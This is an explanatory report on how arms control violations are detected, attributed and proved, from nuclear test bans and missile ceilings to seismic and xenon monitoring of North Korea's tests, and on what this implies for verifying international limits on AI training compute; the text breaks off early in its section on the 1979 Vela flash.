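# Clear and disputed violations in arms control, and what they imply for limits on AI computing

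## Test bans, weapons ceilings and how compliance is judged

Arms control agreements restrict the weapons that states may test, build or keep. Some are test bans, which forbid all nuclear explosions or those of a certain kind or size. Others are ceilings, which limit how many missiles, launchers or warheads a party may hold. Both are worth little unless each side can tell whether the other is complying, and that is much easier in some cases than in others. When North Korea tested a nuclear device underground in September 2017, seismologists around the world reported the shock within hours, and Pyongyang announced the test the same day. By contrast, the argument over whether Russia's 9M729 cruise missile could fly farther than a 1987 treaty allowed lasted more than a decade and continued after the treaty ended.

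A government can hardly deny a nuclear explosion it has just set off. But if it is accused over a missile's range, it can reply, as Moscow did, that the accuser has the range wrong, and outsiders who have never seen the flight data can't easily tell who is right. A violation is deniable when the accused government can reject the charge in this way and nobody can clearly refute the denial. Do agreements last longer when a violation would be clear? And if states limited the computing power used for AI, would a breach be more like the nuclear explosion or the disputed missile range?

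### The agreements and their legal status

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so its parties moved their testing underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy of the explosion, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Neither treaty entered into force until 1990, largely because the Reagan administration doubted that it could verify compliance, but the two governments considered themselves bound in the meantime.

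The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. It is still not in force because all 44 named states with nuclear reactors must ratify it first, and some have not. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, counted 35 ratifications among the 44. Indonesia added one in 2012 and Russia withdrew its own in 2023, which brought the total back to 35. A state can stop testing without a treaty in force, as the United States did when it began a moratorium in 1992, four years before this treaty.

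Most weapons ceilings come from agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two in 1972. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty confined each side's defences against such missiles to two sites, later one. SALT II, in 1979, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 effectively set a ceiling of zero for ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed all they had and agreed to build no more.

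The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, lowered long-range forces to 6,000 warheads, counted under agreed rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. START II, which would have abolished land-based missiles carrying several warheads, never took effect. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads and had no verification provisions of its own. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

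| Agreement | Signed | Entered into force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | In force |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | December 1990 | In force |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | May 1976 | December 1990 | In force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Never | Awaiting ratifications |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | October 1972 | Expired October 1977 |
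| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | October 1972 | Ended June 2002, on US withdrawal |
| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | Abandoned by the United States in 1986 |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | Ended August 2019, on US withdrawal |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | Expired December 2009 |
| START II | January 1993 | Never | Renounced by Russia in June 2002 |
| Moscow Treaty | May 2002 | June 2003 | Replaced by New START in February 2011 |
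| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | Expired February 2026 |

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest nuclear powers were left without an agreed limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. Russia had offered to keep observing the main limits, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), while the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those months passed without a successor agreement. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Presidents Trump, Xi and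 Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting produced only general language on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

### Who watches

Each state mostly monitors the other on its own, from outside the other's borders, with photographic satellites, seismometers, radio interception and aircraft that sample the air. Diplomats call this equipment "national technical means". These methods are older than any of the treaties. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) recounted that the United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, through routine air sampling over the Pacific. The 1963 treaty set up no international monitoring system, and governments at the time seemed content to leave monitoring to the nuclear powers.

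In the mid-1990s, the negotiators of the comprehensive test ban wanted data that every party could see, so they designed a network of more than 300 stations that reports to an organisation in Vienna. It was planned to include 170 seismic stations, which record shaking of the ground, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 that listen for very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 that listen in the oceans. The network has been running for years, although the treaty is not in force. It has to cover the whole world more or less equally, whereas a national agency can concentrate its instruments on the few places that worry it. Hundreds of universities and geological institutes form a third group of watchers, though nobody appointed them. They operate thousands of seismometers to study earthquakes, and these also record explosions.

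On-site inspection is the most intrusive form of monitoring, and it came late to arms control. The SALT agreements relied only on national technical means, such as satellites. Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missile bases. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic interrupted them in 2020 and they never resumed. The comprehensive test ban provides for inspection of a suspicious site, but only once the treaty enters into force.

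Apart from any wish to hide cheating, states have resisted inspectors because the information that proves compliance is also military intelligence. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would have freely photographed each other's territory from the air. The flights could have calmed fears of surprise attack, but they would also have given the US Strategic Air Command the target data it most lacked. The Soviet Union, then much the weaker nuclear power, refused.

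### Who decides

None of those who monitor for nuclear tests issues a binding judgment. The Vienna organisation's data centre locates events, screens out many that are clearly natural and offers technical advice. Under the treaty, each member state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion and which country was responsible, as the National Academy of Sciences explained.

The bilateral treaties set up joint commissions instead. The first, the Standing Consultative Commission, dates from 1972, and the INF Treaty, START I and New START each had their own. Delegates of the two governments met in private to raise complaints, exchange explanations and settle details that the treaty text had left open. A commission could act only when both sides agreed, so an accused party could block any finding against it, and there was no court to appeal to. If talks failed, the complaining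 government could publish its accusation, retaliate, withdraw or put up with the breach, and other countries had to decide for themselves whom to believe.

### Monitoring and verification

The Congressional Research Service distinguished between monitoring and verification, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Monitoring refers to technical capability, and verification to whether that capability is adequate to maintain security. For example, a seismometer in Norway monitors by gathering evidence, and a government verifies when it studies the recording and judges whether it can safely rely on the treaty.

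How good the evidence must be is partly a political choice. Even with a dense seismic network, analysts cannot confidently tell a nuclear explosion below a certain size from a quarry blast or a small earthquake. A ban on all nuclear explosions will therefore always be hard to police for the smallest ones. Whether this matters depends on what a state could learn from such small tests, how likely it is to risk them, and how much good the treaty does in other ways. Seismology helps only a little with the first question and not at all with the other two. In the American debate over the comprehensive ban, supporters argued that any test small enough to escape notice would be too small to affect the strategic balance. Opponents saw many opportunities for evasion and thought that secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage. Better instruments narrow the disagreement but cannot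 end it, because part of it is about how much risk a country should accept in exchange for a limit on its rivals.

Whether to settle the ban or the inspection first has also been a political question. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspection to be working before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted prohibition first and control afterwards. More than a decade later, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin was still complaining that the Americans put control first, which he likened to quarrelling over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was alive in the woods. SIPRI's chapter gives the American answer that there is no point in shooting the bear if there is no way to preserve the skin.

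Some demands for verification have been insincere. According to Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at SALT I, President Nixon told his delegation to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviet side proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known the demand had little chance of being accepted. A government that dislikes a limit can call it unverifiable to avoid arguing about whether it is a good idea. But the same chapter found genuine concerns about verifiability in the great majority of arms control proposals, and it is difficult for outsiders to tell genuine concerns from insincere ones.

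### Training runs, FLOP and chips

Proposals to limit AI by treaty borrow from both kinds of nuclear agreement, but they also use some terms of their own. An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets those numbers. Over weeks or months, computers repeatedly feed the model large amounts of text and other data, measure its errors and adjust the parameters slightly. Each addition or multiplication is one FLOP, short for "floating-point operation", and the total number of FLOP measures the size of the run.

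AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations at the same time. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ per second in a number format widely used for training. Newer chips are faster, but the H100 is still a common yardstick. Analysts measure a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

The quantities are connected by simple multiplication:

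total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand would need 1,000 days to do the same.

A training-run cap limits the left-hand side of that equation for any one model. A company with a million chips complies as long as no single run exceeds the cap, and it may carry out as many smaller runs as it likes. The cap resembles the 150-kiloton limit, which allowed any number of explosions as long as each was small enough. A chip-stock limit applies to the first two terms on the right, so it restricts what someone possesses rather than what they do with it. The holder may run the permitted chips continuously for years on a single model. This limit resembles the ceilings on launchers and warheads. Checking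 compliance with a cap requires reconstructing what the machines did over a period of months, whereas a stock limit requires only a count of the machines, wherever they are.

### Limits on AI computing in December 2026

No binding international agreement of either kind exists as of early December 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for additional duties on models, but it does not ban training runs above any size.

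Washington and Beijing have agreed on other things. In September they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing these in nearly identical words. In November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, mentions no limit on computing in that understanding. It also describes American restrictions on chip sales, under which Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence. These restrictions affect how many chips China has, but they are American export rules that China never agreed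 to, and they don't limit how many chips the United States can have.

Companies have agreed to about as much as governments have. At the end of September, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their systems. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) welcomed the proposal but thought it insufficient without a global agreement. Pachocki's limits concern what models can do, which is harder to measure than FLOP or chips.

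Britain hopes for a G20 deal on AI in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A Chinese-American limit looked unlikely in September, when Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models, saying America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, added that the executive behind the proposal had conceded that a limit the two countries could verify might not be achievable.

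## Five things that make a violation clear

To show that a state has broken an arms control agreement, an accuser must establish that something happened (detection), what it was (identification), who did it (attribution) and that the agreement forbids it (application of the rule). The accuser must also be able to demonstrate all this to people who don't already trust the accusing government (public proof). If one of these five conditions fails, the accused government can dispute the accusation on that point. Real disputes usually involve several failures at once, so invented cases show more clearly what each condition adds.

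### From noticing to naming the culprit

Detection means noticing that something happened or exists. Suppose a treaty bans all mobile missile launchers, and a state keeps one in a disused railway tunnel. The launcher carries the army's markings and cannot be mistaken for anything else, so a single photograph would prove the violation. But the violation goes undetected because nobody has thought to look in the tunnel.

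Identification means establishing what was detected. Suppose seismometers on four continents record a weak shock under a desert that one government controls. The recordings are public, and that government has signed a ban on all nuclear explosions. But a small earthquake or a large mining blast could have produced the same traces, so no one can tell whether there was a nuclear explosion.

Attribution means establishing which state or organisation was responsible. Suppose every nuclear power has signed a test ban, and a nuclear device explodes on a barge in mid-ocean. Laboratories in several countries publish analyses of radioactive dust that only a nuclear explosion could have produced. Four of the nuclear powers had ships in the area that week, but all four deny responsibility, so it remains unclear who caused the explosion. Underground tests rarely raise this difficulty because they take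 place inside a country's borders.

### The rule and the proof

Applying the rule means establishing that the agreement covers the act or object. Suppose a treaty forbids "new types" of bomber. A state publicly displays a bomber with longer wings and new engines, publishes its dimensions and calls it a modernised version of an old one. Everyone knows what the aircraft is, but they still disagree about whether it is a new type.

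SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the 1985 study, describes a treaty as having a core of plainly forbidden conduct surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful conduct, where most disputes arise. One example is a large Soviet radar that looked to American analysts as if it were meant for missile defence, which the ABM Treaty restricted. The Soviet Union could explain it as a radar for tracking objects in space, which was legal. Because the same radar might serve both purposes, a sharper photograph would not have settled the dispute.

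Public proof is evidence that outsiders can check and that the accuser can release without exposing its intelligence sources. For example, an agent in a missile factory might photograph a production ledger that lists a dozen missiles of a forbidden type. The agency that receives the photographs has no doubts, but publishing them would get the agent killed, so the government makes its accusation without them.

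American officials faced a milder version of this problem in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union was encrypting telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends by radio during a test flight, and SALT II forbade encryption that impeded verification. According to SIPRI, when the Americans complained, the Soviet side reportedly asked them to describe the data they needed but were not getting. The American delegation was reluctant to answer fully, because that would have shown Moscow how the United States collected and analysed the signals and where its methods fell short.

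### Bans and limits, events and stocks

Under a total ban, identifying the act is nearly enough to prove a violation. Once analysts have established that a seismic shock was a nuclear explosion, the responsible state can hardly argue that the comprehensive test ban allowed it. Under a numerical limit, analysts must also measure the explosion's size and compare it with the limit, and every measurement has some error.

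*Seismic Verification in the Context of National Security*, a 1988 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on science, worked through the consequences for the 150-kiloton limit. It assumed that yield estimates had an uncertainty of "a factor of two", meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half the estimate and double the estimate. If the Soviet Union exploded 20 devices of exactly 150 kilotons, all of them legal, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one would be estimated at 225 kilotons or more. A government that treated every estimate above 150 kilotons as a breach would therefore soon accuse a state that had complied.

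A reading must therefore always be above the limit to prove a breach. OTA compared this with a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. Police do not ticket a driver whose radar reading is 58.7, but above 65 they have no doubt that the driver was speeding. By that standard, it would take a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to show that a violation had probably occurred.

A government can't safely use this margin to cheat, because random error is as likely to make an explosion look bigger as smaller. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. For three such explosions in a row, the chance was roughly one in 64,000. These odds hold only if the errors are independent. A systematic error shifts every reading the same way, as when seismologists misjudge how well the rock under a test site carries seismic waves. A government that knew of such an error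 in its favour could exploit it. Washington and Moscow argued for years over an error of this kind.

Even a perfect measurement might not have shown whether a test violated the treaty. Designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A single explosion of 155 kilotons could therefore exceed the limit without violating the treaty.

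Arms control uses both bans and numerical limits, and each has been applied to both events and standing stocks. These two distinctions are easy to confuse because the most famous ban concerns explosions, which are events, while the most famous limits concern missiles, which are stocks.

| | Yes-or-no rule | Rule about a quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Comprehensive test ban: no nuclear explosions | Threshold Test Ban Treaty: no weapon test above 150 kilotons. A training-run cap would also belong here |
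| Standing stock | INF Treaty: no ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | New START: at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A chip-stock limit would also belong here |

An explosion lasts only an instant, so a monitor whose instruments are off at the time may never learn of it. A hidden missile doesn't produce a signal like an explosion's, but it still exists a month later, so the monitor can look for it again.

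A single piece of evidence can prove more under a yes-or-no rule than under a limit on quantity. Under the INF Treaty, one photograph of a forbidden missile was enough to prove a breach. New START allowed each side hundreds of missiles, so a photograph of one did not prove a breach. The accuser had to show that the total exceeded the limit, which meant knowing where all the other side's missiles were at about the same time.

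Some yes-or-no rules also depend on a quantity in their definitions. In the INF Treaty that quantity was range, so a photograph of a missile was conclusive only when everyone agreed on how far the missile could fly, and they did not agree on the range of the 9M729.

### Ambiguous, deniable, disputed, tolerated

A violation is ambiguous if a fair-minded observer with all the evidence would still be unsure whether it was one. A violation can be deniable without being ambiguous. The agency that holds the invented factory ledger, for example, sees no ambiguity, but the accused government can still deny everything. A disputed violation is one that the accused government contests, and governments sometimes contest clear charges too. A tolerated violation is one that the other parties know about, or strongly suspect, and decide to live with.

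These words can apply whether or not the breach was deliberate. In 1975 it emerged that CIA researchers had kept samples of biological toxins after President Nixon ordered them all destroyed to bring the United States into line with the Biological Weapons Convention. SIPRI lists this as an unintended violation because the leadership had not wanted it. An open breach is also not "cheating" in the usual sense of secretly preparing a surprise advantage.

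The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some breaches of the 1963 test ban. The treaty forbids any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible, and debris sometimes escaped from underground tests. Each country accused the other of violations, but neither left the treaty. OTA called such breaches "technical" if the treaty is seen as arms control, because they brought no strategic advantage, but real violations if it is seen as environmental protection.

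A government may conceal a violation it could prove. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) examines declassified American documents on other countries' nuclear weapons programmes. It finds that US leaders hid what they knew when they believed a programme was irreversible and that news of it would lead other states to break the rules. The news could make violations seem common and therefore less disgraceful, or frighten a neighbour into seeking its own bomb. In other cases, US leaders shared their information to reassure other states and organise punishment. The lack of a public accusation, even from the best-informed government, is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

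Deniability can even help to end a violation. Pauly (2021) pointed out in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that a state caught pursuing a bomb under cover of a civilian programme can stop while insisting that it never broke the rules. This spares its leaders the political damage of visibly backing down. Complete public proof might make it harder for them to give way.

### How much an alarm proves

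Monitors seldom obtain certainty. More often they have an alarm of some kind, such as a suspicious shock or an unexplained building. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the chance that the alarm reflects real cheating:

chance of cheating after an alarm = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the chance of cheating that a government assumed before the alarm. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a cheating state sets off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that an honest state sets it off.

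If the prior chance of cheating is 5 per cent, the detection rate is 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, the formula gives the chance that an alarm means cheating as 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32 per cent. Among 1,000 such states, 50 would cheat and 45 of those would set off the alarm, but so would 95 of the 950 honest states, so only 45 of the 140 alarms would be genuine. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about one honest state would set off the alarm, and the chance that an alarm means cheating would be 98 per cent.

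Both systems catch the same share of cheats, and the absence of an alarm is about equally reassuring in either, lowering the estimated chance of cheating from 5 per cent to between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent. The systems differ in how far an accusation can persuade people who started with different suspicions. When the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, an alarm raises a trusting government's estimate from 1 per cent to only 8 per cent, and a suspicious government's from 30 to 79 per cent. When the rate is 0.1 per cent, their estimates rise to 90 and nearly 100 per cent. Public proof requires evidence that can bring such different audiences close to agreement.

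The prior probability of a violation depends partly on motive. OTA imagined a treaty that forbids two countries from crossing a frozen river. If the ice is thin and the far bank has nothing worth having, an observer who finds marks on the ice has good reason to doubt that a person made them. The same marks look more incriminating if the ice is thick and there is something valuable on the other side.

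Designers of a monitoring system must also decide how sensitive to make it. A more sensitive system catches more cheating but wrongly accuses more honest states, which can damage cooperation. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, analysed this choice for a government that doesn't know whether its partner would cheat regardless, comply regardless or comply only under threat of detection. In some circumstances, the government's best choice was not to verify at all. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* applies Bayesian reasoning to inspectors' counts of weapons, combining the inspectors' prior trust with the uncertainty of their equipment.

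*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to show that a verification system with more ambiguous results may deter violations better and give fewer false alarms than one that provides the unambiguous evidence American officials had long wanted. Suppose a camera takes perfect pictures of one depot out of ten, while a set of ground sensors covers all ten but sometimes confuses a missile carrier with a heavy lorry. The camera provides better proof, but the sensors may do more to deter a government tempted to cheat.

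### When civilian and military uses look alike

False alarms will be common wherever innocent activity resembles the forbidden kind. This often happens with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) points out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little. The paper proposes two properties that differ between technologies. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, given how the objects look, how states develop and deploy them, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors need to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart. High integration makes it riskier to let them look, because they will also see things unrelated to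 the treaty.

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to agree on once missiles could be distinguished from space rockets. In the mid-1960s the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of site, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Other scholars credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that pointed to differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

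An agreement can survive one of two difficulties: military and civilian uses may be hard to tell apart, or the technology may be so widespread that inspections would reveal too much about a country's armed forces. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so monitors have to go inside. States accepted inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 partly because nuclear plants are isolated and reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Ships are used throughout navies and trade, but battleships are easy to tell from freighters, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspections.

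When both difficulties occur together, the technology is in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons are an example, and three rounds of talks on them failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was harmless but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could disclose too much. The Shuttle was easy to detect. The difficulty, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as a problem of detection, was identifying its purpose and deciding whether a ban should cover it.

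They tested the theory on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases. They coded 23 of these as strongly supporting it. But only five cases fall in the dead zone, and one of these is motor vehicles, which they record no state trying to limit. Of the other four, only biological weapons produced an agreement, and it has no verification system.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the signs of its purpose will be in code that states won't reveal. They suggest limiting behaviour that has visible effects instead, though other states could then respond only after the damage was done. But their cases exclude technologies that are only components of weapons, such as the microprocessor, so their results do not directly test a limit on chips. Inspectors would not need to distinguish civilian from military computing if a limit covered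 both, but they might still see secrets, and governments would have to restrict civilian uses that they value.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applied their scheme to the large clusters of chips that train AI models and found that they fit neither the missile pattern nor the biological one. Monitoring is easier because a cluster is an industrial installation that uses a lot of power and depends on a concentrated supply of chips. But the same machines may also serve commercial products or intelligence work. Daley distinguished secret clusters, which monitors have to detect, from training runs spread across several companies or countries. With a distributed run, monitors might know about every machine involved and still have to work out which computations belonged to the run and who was responsible for it.

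## Nuclear explosions: what monitors can prove and where proof runs out

Large nuclear explosions come closer than any other forbidden act in arms control to meeting all five conditions. An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the whole Earth, so monitors can record them without entering the country responsible. The monitors then have to work out where the waves came from and what caused them.

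### From a tremor to a nuclear test

Rock carries two main kinds of wave. Compressional waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air, and travel at about 6 kilometres a second near the surface. Shear waves move the rock from side to side and travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second. The farther a station is from the source, the longer the gap between their arrivals. Within a few hundred kilometres, each second of delay corresponds to about 8 kilometres.

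A distance alone puts the source somewhere on a circle around the station, and the circles from three stations cross at roughly one place. In practice, analysts combine the arrival times from every station and search for the latitude, longitude, depth and starting time that best fit one equation per station:

arrival time = starting time + travel time from the source

Analysts need at least four arrival times to solve for four unknowns, and more arrival times reduce the error. The fit is never perfect because rock varies from place to place, so they draw an ellipse on the map that probably contains the source. Some stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres or more. A wave reaches the sensors one after another, and the timing shows which direction it came from. A single array can therefore produce a rough location.

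Seismologists can tell that many earthquakes are not nuclear tests because they start far below 12 kilometres, and nobody has drilled much deeper than that. To estimate depth, seismologists look for an echo, the part of the wave that first travels upwards, bounces off the surface and reaches distant stations shortly after the direct wave. A deeper source produces a longer delay. If the source is within a few kilometres of the surface, the echo overlaps the direct wave, and depth no longer helps to distinguish an earthquake from a bomb.

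For shallow events, the balance between compressional and shear waves is more useful. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock suddenly slip past each other, which produces strong shear waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so its compressional waves are strong and its shear waves comparatively weak. Seismologists also compare a new recording with old ones from the same region. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 tremor occurred close to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the tremor's waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the area more than those of China's old nuclear tests.

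Mining companies usually fire a row of charges a fraction of a second apart, which leaves a ripple in the seismic recording. But a single large chemical explosion produces much the same waves as a nuclear explosion of equal energy, so seismologists can't distinguish the two from the recording. Few people, however, have a reason to set off several thousand tonnes of chemical explosive at once.

Radioactive gas can show whether an explosion was nuclear. Nuclear fission creates radioactive forms of xenon, which hardly react with anything and can seep up through cracks in the rock. Chemical explosives produce none. *A new era of nuclear test verification* (Auer and Prior, 2014) describes how monitoring stations collect xenon by pumping air through filters for up to 24 hours. The analysis takes about three more days. Specialists then run a weather model backwards to find where the air had been.

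Nuclear power stations and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, but in different proportions. An explosion produces more xenon-133m and xenon-135, relative to xenon-133, than a reactor does. Monitors have to make this comparison quickly, because half of any xenon-135 decays in about nine hours. Xenon-133 takes more than five days to fall by half, long enough for the wind to carry a measurable trace thousands of kilometres. But if the rock holds the gas in, there may be nothing to collect.

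### Why outsiders can check the evidence

About nine in ten stations in the Vienna organisation's network send their data within 30 seconds of recording it. The data centre sends the raw recordings and its own results to all the states that have signed the comprehensive test ban, along with a daily bulletin that typically lists more than 100 events. Earthquake institutes publish many of their own recordings, which anyone can download.

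A government that doubts a finding can therefore have its own seismologists repeat the work from the recordings. To fake an explosion, an accuser would have to insert matching waves, with the right timing, into records that dozens of countries keep, including some of its rivals. The accuser also reveals little by publishing the recordings, because everyone already knows where these seismometers are, whereas the agency with the invented factory ledger had nothing it could publish as safely.

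### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only country to have tested nuclear weapons openly in this century, and its tests took place while the network was still growing. The Arms Control Association compiled the seismic figures for the first three:

| | 9 October 2006 | 25 May 2009 | 12 February 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the network in operation | About 60% | Over 70% | Over 85% |
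| Magnitude | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Seismic stations that recorded the test | 22 | 61 | 94 |
| Area of the location ellipse | 880 km² | 265 km² | 181 km² |
| Radioactive xenon | Canada, two weeks later | None | Japan and Russia, seven to eight weeks later |

A circle with an area of 880 square kilometres has a radius of about 17 kilometres, and one with an area of 181 square kilometres has a radius of about 8. Even North Korea's first and weakest test was detected in Bolivia, more than 17,000 kilometres away. According to Auer and Prior, signatory states received the first estimates of magnitude and location about an hour after the 2013 test, before North Korea announced it.

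North Korea's tests of January 2016, September 2016 and September 2017 measured about magnitude 4.8, 5.1 and 6.1. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the 2017 test shook the ground about 20 times as strongly as the January 2016 test. More than 100 monitoring facilities registered the 2017 test, according to *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO).

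The network's stations detected radioactive xenon from North Korea's 2006 and 2013 tests but not from its 2009 test. The main evidence that the 2009 explosion was nuclear was the size of the shock and North Korea's announcement. A chemical explosion that large would have required a tunnel packed with thousands of tonnes of explosive. Hardly anyone believed this had happened, but the seismic recordings alone could not rule it out.

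A station at Takasaki in Japan collected one sample of xenon from the 2013 test on 8 April, 55 days after the explosion, when less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 remained. Xenon-131m decays more slowly, so the ratio between the two changes with age. From that ratio, analysts estimated that the fission had happened about 50 days earlier, which was consistent with the date of the test. Under very favourable conditions, fresh xenon can also show whether a bomb contained uranium or plutonium, but this sample came too late for that.

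The yields and designs of North Korea's tests remained uncertain. Most estimates of the 2017 yield ran from about 100 kilotons to well over 200, because the conversion from seismic magnitude to yield depends on the depth of the explosion and the surrounding rock. In January 2016 North Korea said it had tested a hydrogen bomb, but many foreign experts doubted it because the shock was about the same size as in 2013. The same claim in September 2017 was easier to believe because the explosion was much larger. Seismic waves can be used to estimate how much energy a device released, but not to determine its design.

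None of these doubts would help a government accused of breaking a total ban. North Korea, however, has never signed the comprehensive test ban, so its tests did not violate the treaty, though they broke a widely observed norm and, after 2006, UN Security Council resolutions. It also wanted the world to know about them. The six tests are therefore good evidence of what monitors can detect and prove, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a state that had signed the ban denied everything despite the same recordings.

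### The Vela flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, used to detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, recorded a double flash over the ocean somewhere between southern Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear fireball flashes twice because the shock wave around it briefly becomes opaque. Vela satellites had picked up the same pattern in dozens of known tests.

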